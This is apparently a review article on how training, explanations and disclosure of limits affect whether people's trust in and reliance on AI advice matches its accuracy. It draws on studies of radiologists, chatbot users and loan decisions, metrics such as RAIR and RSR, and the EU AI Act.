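# Calibrating trust in algorithmic decisions through training, explanation and disclosure: what the evidence shows

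## What calibrated trust is and why organisations train and explain

Calibrated trust is trust in an automated system that rises and falls with the system's accuracy. The idea comes from research on autopilots and industrial control rooms. It now guides work on algorithmic advice such as risk scores for loan applicants, suggested diagnoses and chatbot answers. Organisations that introduce such advice usually train users, explain its outputs or disclose its limits, in the hope that users will follow good advice and reject bad advice.

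An experiment with radiologists shows the kind of error these organisations are trying to prevent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of breast findings that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the system was simulated. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers, so even the most experienced group misgraded more than half of the images that had a wrong suggestion.

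These drops show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but not how much harm a hospital should expect in routine screening. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. Only five readers belonged to the most experienced group, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The researchers also acknowledged, as the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging reported, that they had not compared these results with readings done without the AI, so some of the 12 images may have been hard to read even without a wrong suggestion.

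*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes that comparison, because its nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called only 23.3% of scans unremarkable, down from 63.3% when they read the same scans alone. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it did not change. Each group supplied only 30 such readings, so the protective effect of experience is uncertain, and in the mammography study it was only partial. In both studies, though, the AI's errors swayed inexperienced readers.

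### Trust, reliance and the two ways to go wrong

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on a system's output, while reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice. Lee and See drew this distinction in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, because earlier authors had used "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions alike. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. A manager therefore cannot conclude from higher trust scores on a questionnaire after a training course that staff now follow the system more often, or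 that they follow it in the right cases.

Lee and See take the notion of calibration partly from Bonnie Muir's 1987 work. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) restates calibrated trust as trust that corresponds exactly to what the system can do and how it actually performs. Trust above that level is overtrust, and below it is distrust. Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so someone whose trust barely changes while the system's accuracy varies widely has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to a particular moment and situation, rather than to the system as a whole.

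A person can hold a correct general opinion of a system and still use it badly. Suppose a clerk knows that a system is right in 80 cases out of 100. If she follows it every time, she accepts all 20 errors. To do better, she has to recognise at least some of the cases it gets wrong. Calibrated trust can therefore mean trust that matches accuracy across systems or trust that matches accuracy from case to case. The second is much harder to achieve.

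The older terms for people's behaviour towards automation come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They called relying on automation too much misuse, and neglecting it disuse. They noted that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Lee and See give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Current research on advice uses narrower terms. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is following right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

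Parasuraman and Riley also described a lesser-known category, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. If a hospital doubles a radiologist's caseload on the day it installs an AI reader, on-screen explanations will not solve the problem this creates.

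Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated advice over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. It leads people to act on wrong suggestions, as the mammography readers did, and to miss things the system doesn't flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The set of examinations was small and deliberately rich in errors. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If that holds more widely, part of what is called automation bias is a general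 weakness in how people take advice, which correcting their beliefs about machines will not remove.

Algorithmic advice is often good, so users should not simply be more suspicious of it. In MASAI, a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants that Sánchez summarises, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. If a blanket warning made radiologists ignore the system, they would miss those additional cancers.

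### The same problem with chatbots

The mammography readers saw only a category, whereas a chatbot returns fluent prose on almost any subject and rarely declines to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how this affects people who are free to admit that they do not know. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could leave questions unanswered, but only some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

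The researchers picked questions that the model almost always answered wrongly, so the experiments measure how people respond to bad advice and don't show how often chatbots give it. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of these questions right, though all three that the researchers tried failed on the hardest one. An advantage of this design is that users had no good reason to defer to the model. When advice is mostly good, following it is sensible, and nobody can tell a lazy user from a rational one.

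Participants still deferred to the model. In the first experiment, those without the model withheld an answer on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a replication that used prerecorded wrong answers to rule out technical failures, the figures were 44% and 3%. When results were pooled across the conditions without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the model and 9.2% with it. One experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the mean was 29.6 without the model and 75.9 with it.

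The fall in correct answers is the most informative of these results because it shows that the advice displaced some answers participants would have got right by themselves. If participants had used the advice only when they didn't know the answer, wrong answers would have replaced "I don't know", but the number of correct answers would not have fallen.

Financial stakes helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the model less (4.93 times out of six, down from 5.44), and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Participants in the same experiment who had the same stakes but no model reached 33%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as it does in many search engines. People who saw it withheld an answer on 1% of questions without stakes and 7% with them, compared with 35% and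 39% for those who had no advice. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that people can still use their own judgement when they have a reason to, but that the model changes their willingness to use it. This fits the data, although the sums were tiny and all the questions were of one type. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

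### What training, explanation and disclosure are supposed to change

Each of the usual remedies is based on a guess about why people follow wrong advice. RSNA reported that, after the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing readers the system's confidence, teaching them about its reasoning and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Lee and See had already divided the information people base their trust on into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Disclosure mostly covers performance, explanation mostly covers process, and a good training course can cover all three.

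Disclosure of limits is information on how often, where and why a system fails. Organisations disclose limits on the assumption that users hold a false belief about the system's accuracy and will rely on it differently once they hold a true one. Daily work often does not correct such beliefs. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospitalisations, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot notice such a pattern. Confidence scores apply the same idea to single cases. A score is the system's own estimate of how likely a particular output is to be right, and it is meant to show users where to look harder.

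An explanation describes why the system produced a particular output, for instance by listing the factors that weighed most or giving a written rationale. The hope is that users will compare the reasons with what they know and notice when the reasons are bad. This works only if users can judge the reasons and take the time to do so. Otherwise, an explanation may simply make the system seem more competent. In the mammography experiment, the interface displayed its results as a heatmap over the image, and readers still followed the wrong suggestions. There was no comparison group without the heatmap, so the experiment did not measure the heatmap's effect.

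Training takes two forms that are easily confused. AI literacy training teaches how AI systems generally work, how they fail and how to check them, and aims to shape users' background expectations and habits. Error-exposure training lets users practise on cases where the system makes mistakes and then tells them which outputs were wrong, so that they learn from experience what its failures look like. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, the system made no errors on the ten opening images, which gave readers good reason to believe it afterwards. Many product demonstrations also show only correct outputs.

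All these measures give users knowledge or skill. The effect of a ten-cent stake on the film questions suggests that effort and motivation also matter, and informing users better does not necessarily make them more careful.

The measures also serve people with different interests. The person who decides with the system, such as a radiologist or a benefits officer, needs help with the case at hand and faces risks whether they follow the advice or reject it. Sánchez notes that a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the misdiagnosis, and one who rejects a right recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. The manager who deploys the system sees many cases at once and needs to know whether staff decide better with it than without it. The patient or applicant whose case is being decided usually doesn't see the advice, so guidance on when to follow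 it doesn't help them. They need a reason they can understand and, where the law provides for it, contest.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these measures a legal duty. It covers providers, who develop systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. Three of its articles correspond closely to the measures above.

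Article 4 concerns AI literacy and covers providers and deployers of AI systems at every level of risk. The original wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 4 AI literacy*, required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has weakened this duty. The new text, which Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes in full in *AI literacy*, requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy in any individual. In the recitals, lawmakers justify the change by citing the burden on smaller firms and complaints that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, though they still call literacy a strategic priority. In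 practice, an employer can now comply by running suitable courses, without showing that they made anyone better at spotting wrong advice.

Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and public benefits. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires providers to give deployers instructions that state, among other things, the system's level of accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that can reduce it. This disclosure goes first to the deploying organisation, and whether it reaches the person using the system depends on that organisation. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

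These two duties do not apply yet. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and according to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* it postponed the high-risk obligations by 16 months for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and by 12 months for products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until then, the softened Article 4 is the only one of the three that is binding. Article 14 will require awareness of automation bias, but a radiologist can be fully aware of it and still grade the next image the way the system suggests.

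## How to measure whether trust matches accuracy

To judge how well people use a system's advice, an evaluator needs to know, for each case, whether the advice was right and whether the user accepted it. This gives four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

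The evaluator then works out how often users accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second, in percentage points. A user who accepts all the right advice and none of the wrong advice scores 100 points, while one who accepts everything scores zero. A user who decides by tossing a coin also scores zero on average. The overall acceptance rate can hide these differences, because if the advice is right half the time, the perfect user and the coin-tosser both accept about 50% of it.

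In a yes/no task, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. When there are more options, as with mammogram grades, someone can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong grade, so the evaluator also has to record how many final answers are correct.

### A gain in accuracy without better judgement

Measuring only final accuracy can mislead an evaluator. Suppose an organisation tests explanations on a yes/no task with 200 cases, and the advice is right in 160.

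| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 160) | 120 (75%) | 144 (90%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | 16 (40%) | 26 (65%) |
| Discrimination | 35 points | 25 points |
| Correct final answers (of 200) | 144 (72%) | 158 (79%) |

The correct answers are the right suggestions that users accepted plus the wrong ones they rejected, so the group with explanations gets 144 + 14 = 158. Users in this group accepted more of both the right and the wrong suggestions, 85% of the total instead of 68%. Since four out of five suggestions were right, this raised the number of correct answers even though users accepted many more errors. A manager who saw only the bottom row would therefore call the explanations a success. Someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have scored 80%, better than either group.

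The gain can become a loss if the system is less accurate. If the advice were right in only 100 of the 200 cases and users behaved in the same way, those without explanations would get 75 + 60 = 135 answers right (67.5%), and those with explanations 90 + 35 = 125 (62.5%). Explanations raise the acceptance of right advice by 15 points and of wrong advice by 25 points. If p is the share of advice that is right, explanations change users' accuracy by 15p − 25(1 − p) points, which is positive only if the advice is right more than 62.5% of the time. Users might notice that a system errs often and become more cautious, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that acceptance rates from one system carry over to another.

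Discrimination, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, tends to shrink as both rates approach 100%, even if users are just as able to tell good advice from bad. Comparing odds is one way to check for this. Without explanations, the odds of accepting right advice are 4.5 times the odds of accepting wrong advice, and with explanations they are about 4.8 times. By this measure users' judgement hardly changed, whereas the difference in rates suggests that it got worse. Neither measure shows enough improvement to account for the seven extra points of accuracy. Publishing both acceptance rates is safest, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

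### Why trust, reliance and accuracy come apart

Lee and See's reasons only partly explain why people don't always act on their trust. Questionnaires usually ask about a system as a whole, often once at the end of a session, whereas users accept or reject advice one case at a time. People can also trust a system for bad reasons. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, points out that users may trust a system highly merely because it agrees with them. Their trust is then a poor guide to whether they would catch its mistakes.

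Reliance and accuracy can diverge because accuracy also depends on factors unrelated to the user's attitude, mainly how often the advice is right and how often the user would have been right alone. In the worked example, the same rise in acceptance increases accuracy by seven points with one system and reduces it by five with another. If users had also rated each system as more trustworthy when it gave explanations, trust and reliance would have risen together in both cases, even though accuracy fell in one of them.

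### Comparing answers before and after the advice

The four-cell table counts agreement as reliance. If a user already correctly thinks that a hotel review is fake and the system also labels it fake, the table records her as accepting correct advice, although the advice changed nothing. To avoid this, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask users for an answer before they see the advice and a final answer afterwards, and leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice.

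Their two measures cover the cases of disagreement:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** applies when the user starts with a wrong answer and receives right advice. It is the share of these cases in which the user switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** applies when the user starts with a right answer and receives wrong advice. It is the share of these cases in which the user keeps the right answer.

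Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both range from 0 to 1. A user who always follows the advice has an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never changes an answer has the reverse. A user scores 1 on both only by accepting correct advice whenever their first answer was wrong and rejecting wrong advice whenever their first answer was right.

Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an online experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the system's verdict. The others also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict highlighted in colour. The system, an older kind of text classifier called a support vector machine, was usually 86% accurate, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

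RAIR was 29.6% for participants without explanations and 38.9% for those with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 71.9% without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' average trust rating on a seven-point scale was almost the same, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. If the gain in RAIR is real, the explanations changed how people used correct advice without changing their stated trust.

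Trust still predicted behaviour within the experiment. Participants who trusted the system more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they were more likely to give up wrong answers for right advice, but also right answers for wrong advice. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if trust moved people towards the system whether or not it was right. In that case, a course that only raised trust should increase both kinds of switching.

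Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations did more than make people accept more advice, because RSR would otherwise have fallen significantly. The experiment is too small to support this, since the margin of error for RSR allows for a fall as large as the gain in RAIR. The task was also very hard. People working alone judged about 55% of the reviews correctly, barely better than guessing. When they received advice, they scored 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them. The paper's findings on self-confidence are best set aside, because the text reports a larger rise with explanations but the averages show a smaller one.

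RAIR and RSR also make it possible to work out whether advice is worth having. Let W be the number of cases in which the user starts wrong and the advice is right, and R the number in which the user starts right and the advice is wrong. If users don't change their answers when they and the system agree, advice improves on their own first answers when

RAIR × W > (1 − RSR) × R,

that is, when they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Their final answers beat the system working alone when

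RSR × R > (1 − RAIR) × W.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when people using the system's advice do better than either they or the system would alone. That definition sets two conditions, but their paper gives only the one that compares users with the system. In their experiment, neither group did significantly better with advice than without it, so by that definition neither group relied on it appropriately.

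Both measures require participants to answer before seeing the advice, which changes the task. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to change their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that this could partly explain the low RAIR. Many workplaces show the advice at once, so their staff may behave differently from the participants.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

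Counting every accepted error as over-reliance can lead to a contradiction, as in the worked example. Users with explanations made 42 mistakes, 26 by accepting wrong advice and 16 by rejecting right advice, so their main problem seems to be over-reliance, and it seems they should accept less. Yet accepting everything would have led to only 40 mistakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds the same contradiction in published research. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they use it too little, but most of their losses come from accepting its errors.

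The contradiction comes from judging each decision by how it turned out. If a system is right in nine out of ten similar cases and the user's own guess is less reliable, following the system is sensible even in the case where it is wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore compare users with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the user's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how often each answer tends to be right in such cases. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone goes with the AI when its answer differs from their own. The appropriate level is the one the ideal decision-maker would choose. A person over-relies if their level is higher and under-relies if it is lower.

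In an invented example, a user and a system disagree on 60 cases in a yes/no task, so exactly one of them is right each time. The system is right in 36 of the 40 routine cases but only four of the 20 unusual ones. Always following the system gives 40 correct answers, and always keeping the user's own answer gives 20. Guo and colleagues call the better of these two results the baseline. The benchmark is the result of an ideal decision-maker, who follows the system in the routine cases and overrules it in the unusual ones, which gives 36 + 16 = 52 correct answers.

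Now take two users who both fall short of 52:

- Anna follows the system in 40 cases, exactly as often as she should, but she picks 30 routine and 10 unusual ones. If her choices within each group are otherwise random, she gets about 38 right. All 14 lost answers are *discrimination loss*, because an ideal decision-maker who followed the system equally often would have got 52.
- Ben follows the system in all 60 cases and gets 40 right. Someone who accepts everything has no cases left to choose between, so all 12 of his lost answers are *reliance loss*.

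Ben and Anna have nearly equal scores but need different help. Ben has to learn that the system is fallible and that he should sometimes overrule it. Anna already overrules it often enough, so telling her to trust it more or less would not help. She needs help recognising the unusual cases. In real data, most people have both kinds of loss, and the two add up to their whole distance from the benchmark. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 12 answers, to make results from different tasks comparable.

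They reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI advice and several kinds of explanation. Explanations had improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong, and Bansal's team suspected over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss, so warning these participants to trust the AI less would have barely improved their performance.

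Another was a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the algorithm's recommendation straight away, and others gave their own estimate first. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to bring the amount of reliance closer to the right level without making people better at telling cases apart. The result is also evidence that the two-step procedure used to calculate RAIR and RSR changes the behaviour it measures.

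The third reanalysis, of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, showed a design problem. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using their judgments as well as the AI's. When the benchmark is that close to the baseline, an experiment cannot show whether people and the AI together can outperform the AI alone, whatever explanations are tested.

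One limit of the framework is that in many tasks every case is unique, so nobody knows how often the AI is right in cases exactly like it. The main analysis by Guo and colleagues assumes that the ideal decision-maker could have predicted the outcomes that happened to occur, which sets the benchmark too high and can make people's judgement of cases look worse than it was. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this. They also note that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, and their method does not separate the two. The method applies only when the final choice is between the user's answer and the AI's, so it does not cover a valuer who settles on a price halfway between them.

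### Calibration across systems and across cases

These measures all concern calibration across cases, but many studies instead test whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on trust calibration and found that this comparison was the most common test. In a typical design, some participants work with a system that is right 90% of the time and others with one that is right 60% of the time. If the first group reports more trust, the researchers conclude that trust is calibrated.

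Wischnewski and colleagues object that such a result is only relative. People who expect 95% accuracy from a system that achieves 80%, and 85% from one that achieves 60%, rank the systems correctly but overestimate both. Some papers calculate the correlation between trust and reliability across several levels of reliability, but this has the same weakness, because trust can follow reliability closely and still be too high throughout. Trust can also change too much when reliability changes. Merritt and colleagues, who had measured the strength of this response, warned that the most responsive people may be overreacting.

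Other researchers avoid this problem by working out the ideal behaviour in advance. Jensen and colleagues asked participants to find dangerous vehicles in a set of images, checking each image themselves or delegating it to an automated aid. Participants earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate from the aid's reliability how many images a person should delegate. Delegating 18 could then count as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. This sets an absolute standard, but Wischnewski and colleagues caution that people may delegate more just to save themselves work. Participants could also, like Anna, delegate the ideal number but choose the wrong images, which the total wouldn't show.

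Which of the two kinds of calibration an organisation needs to measure depends on its purpose. Before replacing one system with another, it can compare trust across systems to see whether staff adjust their overall level of trust. If it wants staff to catch a particular system's errors, it has to measure acceptance case by case. Many studies do neither. Only two of the 96 papers Wischnewski and colleagues included came from medicine, partly because many of the medical studies they considered had tried to raise trust without checking whether the system deserved it.

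### One behaviour, several rates of over-reliance

Researchers who measure reliance case by case have not settled on a method. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the plain four-cell approach, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two followed Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology leads users to better or worse decisions. This "dominance" approach also compares the user's answers before and after the advice, but uses odds ratios instead of proportions, according to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024).

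The terms also conflict. Switching from a wrong answer to correct advice is called appropriate reliance in the four-cell approach, correct AI reliance by Schemmer and colleagues, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance approach. A reported increase in over-reliance may therefore mean that the intervention worked.

Even when studies agree on the word, they can divide by different totals. Suppose that advice is wrong in 40 of 200 yes/no cases. In 20 of these the user starts out wrong too and sticks with that answer. In the other 20 she starts out right, and the advice talks her out of her answer in 10. There are also 60 cases in which she starts out wrong and the advice is right, so she and the system initially disagree in 80 cases. Her rate of over-reliance depends on the formula:

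| What counts as over-reliance | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers that match wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all right first answers that met wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Right first answers given up, out of all initial disagreements (the formula in Raees and Papangelis) | 10 of 80 | 12.5% |

Nobody can compare such percentages between studies without checking the formula. A meta-analysis that pooled them would mix different quantities.

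Final accuracy was the most common measure in the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, appearing in 16. Thirteen studies reported a rate of over-reliance, but only eight reported a rate of under-reliance. Without the under-reliance rate, readers cannot tell whether users became more discerning or began to reject all advice. Eight studies recorded how often users agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis don't count these as measures of appropriate reliance, because both rise when users follow the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong. Twenty studies also used questionnaires, on trust, confidence or mental effort for example, but they conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

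Almost all of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that users either accept or reject it. But a chatbot's draft letter may contain nine accurate statements and one false one, and the user can keep some and rewrite others. Raees and Papangelis found very little research on how to measure reliance on such output. An evaluator can use the four-cell table by splitting a draft into factual claims and checking which ones the user kept, although this doesn't measure tone, emphasis or omissions.

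## Telling users in advance how often and where the system fails

Suppose a council introduces a system that recommends accepting or rejecting housing benefit applications, and its developers know it is right in 90% of cases. The developers can tell staff about the other 10% in several ways, each of which gives staff different information to act on.

| Type of disclosure | Example | What staff could do with it |
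|---|---|---|
| One accuracy figure | "The system is right in 90% of cases." | Decide how far to rely on the system in general |
| Examples | Two applications it judged correctly and two it got wrong | Watch for similar applications, if they can tell what the examples have in common |
| Kinds of case that go wrong | "The system is right in only 40% of cases where the applicant is self-employed." | Work through those applications themselves |
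| A reason for the errors | "The system learned from monthly payslips, so it misreads irregular income." | Anticipate errors that nobody has listed, for instance with seasonal workers |
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Check important decisions." | Remember that errors occur, without knowing where |

An accuracy figure or a disclaimer is the same for every case, so it can make staff follow the system more or less often, but it doesn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

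### A single accuracy figure

Suppose a system is right in 75% of yes/no cases, and a user working alone is right in 60%. If she can't tell which cases the system gets wrong, she does best to follow it every time. If she instead tries to match the system's accuracy by following it in a random 75% of cases and overruling it in the rest, she will be right in only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of cases.

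Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether telling people a model's accuracy changes their behaviour. In their first experiment, 1,994 American crowdworkers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. They gave an answer, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions.

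Participants followed the model more often when told it was 90% or 95% accurate. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure, so a low number did not work as a warning. Even the high figures had a modest effect. When participants initially disagreed with the model, the stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to its answer. Halfway through, they saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained only about 1.4%.

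Two further experiments varied the model's score on that screen. When the score was only 55%, participants who had been told the model was 60% accurate behaved similarly to those told 90%, but those told 50% still behaved differently from those told 90%. The score on the screen affected how often people followed the model regardless of the stated figure. Few workplaces have such a screen, so a stated figure may influence people there for longer. It therefore matters whether the figure comes from cases like the ones they handle. Yin and colleagues point out that a model may not be as accurate on the data it is used on as it was in testing.

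Yin's team measured how often people followed the model, but not whether they followed it in the right cases. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) measured both in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. Their 281 participants judged ten loan applications before and after seeing a system's advice, which was right for seven. One group saw only the advice, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and the rest read that figure alongside a comparison, such as the reliability of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

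Stating the system's accuracy had no significant effect on any measure of reliance, including RAIR and RSR. Participants judged 54% of the applications correctly without the figure and 55% with it. Those who also read a comparison did significantly worse, at 48%. He et al. suggest that the comparisons made people more aware that the system could err, but these participants did not agree with it significantly less often, so the drop remains unexplained. In a second study, 248 people each saw comparisons from several domains, and these did not lead to appropriate reliance either.

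Anyone who had followed the system every time would have scored 70%. He and colleagues think that participants understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own ability, an explanation they leave for later studies to test. The task was hard. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice got 43% of the cases right. An exploratory analysis by Yin's team fits this explanation. Their participants tended to trust the model more after learning that it had outscored them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. An organisation that discloses a system's accuracy should therefore also tell users how well people like them do on the same cases without it.

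### Disclaimers and model information labels

A standing disclaimer contains even less information than an accuracy figure, because it doesn't state how often errors occur. It can do harm if it makes people more cautious about everything. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 yes/no cases, and a disclaimer makes users reject an extra tenth of both its right and its wrong advice. They lose nine correct answers and gain one.

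Users may also stop noticing the disclaimer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, draw on earlier research on alert fatigue, in which people start to ignore messages that appear continuously. A disclaimer under every chatbot answer is one such message. The evidence on more general messages about chatbots is mixed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) examined how messages about language models affect people's reliance on the models' explanations, and the researchers describe the effects as nuanced. An organisation therefore can't assume that a general message will make people more careful.

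Model information labels are much more detailed. The best known, model cards, document what a model is for, how its developers evaluated it and what its limits are. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that nobody had yet tested conclusively whether such information helps people use a model's recommendations, or which people it helps. A label may help a manager choose between systems, but a benefits officer with one application on her screen would have to remember which of the documented limits applies to it. The instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires will present the same difficulty unless deployers turn them into something staff can use when making a decision.

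### Examples and a warning about unstable results

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues compared five ways of introducing an AI system that assesses skin lesions. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 418 adults in the United Kingdom, a sample that reflected the population by age, sex and region. Each participant rated 15 of the system's assessments. Each assessment consisted of an image of the lesion, a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of melanoma, another score for how closely the image matched the system's training data, and a heatmap of the areas that influenced the result.

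All participants learned how accurate the system was overall. The introductions differed in what else they contained:

- **Low information:** no examples.
- **Positive examples:** two assessments in which the system was confident.
- **Negative examples:** two assessments in which it was unsure.
- **Full disclosure:** one confident and one unsure assessment.
- **Limitation:** the same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image can change the results greatly, even though the lesion stays the same.

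For every case, participants rated their trust in the assessment, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. They also completed a questionnaire about their overall trust in the system before and after the task. The 10% of participants who best estimated the accuracy could earn a bonus, which encouraged careful ratings without favouring high or low ones.

Positive and negative examples led to similar ratings, and neither reliably changed ratings compared with no examples. However, the negative examples showed assessments that were uncertain but not necessarily wrong, so showing people outright errors might have had more effect.

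Unexpectedly, the limitation group rated both their trust in individual assessments and the assessments' likely accuracy about six points higher than the low-information group did. Their overall trust was also higher, but not significantly so once the researchers controlled for participants' general propensity to trust automation and other background factors. Even the case-by-case effect may not come from the warning. The full-disclosure group received everything except the demonstration with the altered images, and its ratings did not differ significantly from the limitation group's.

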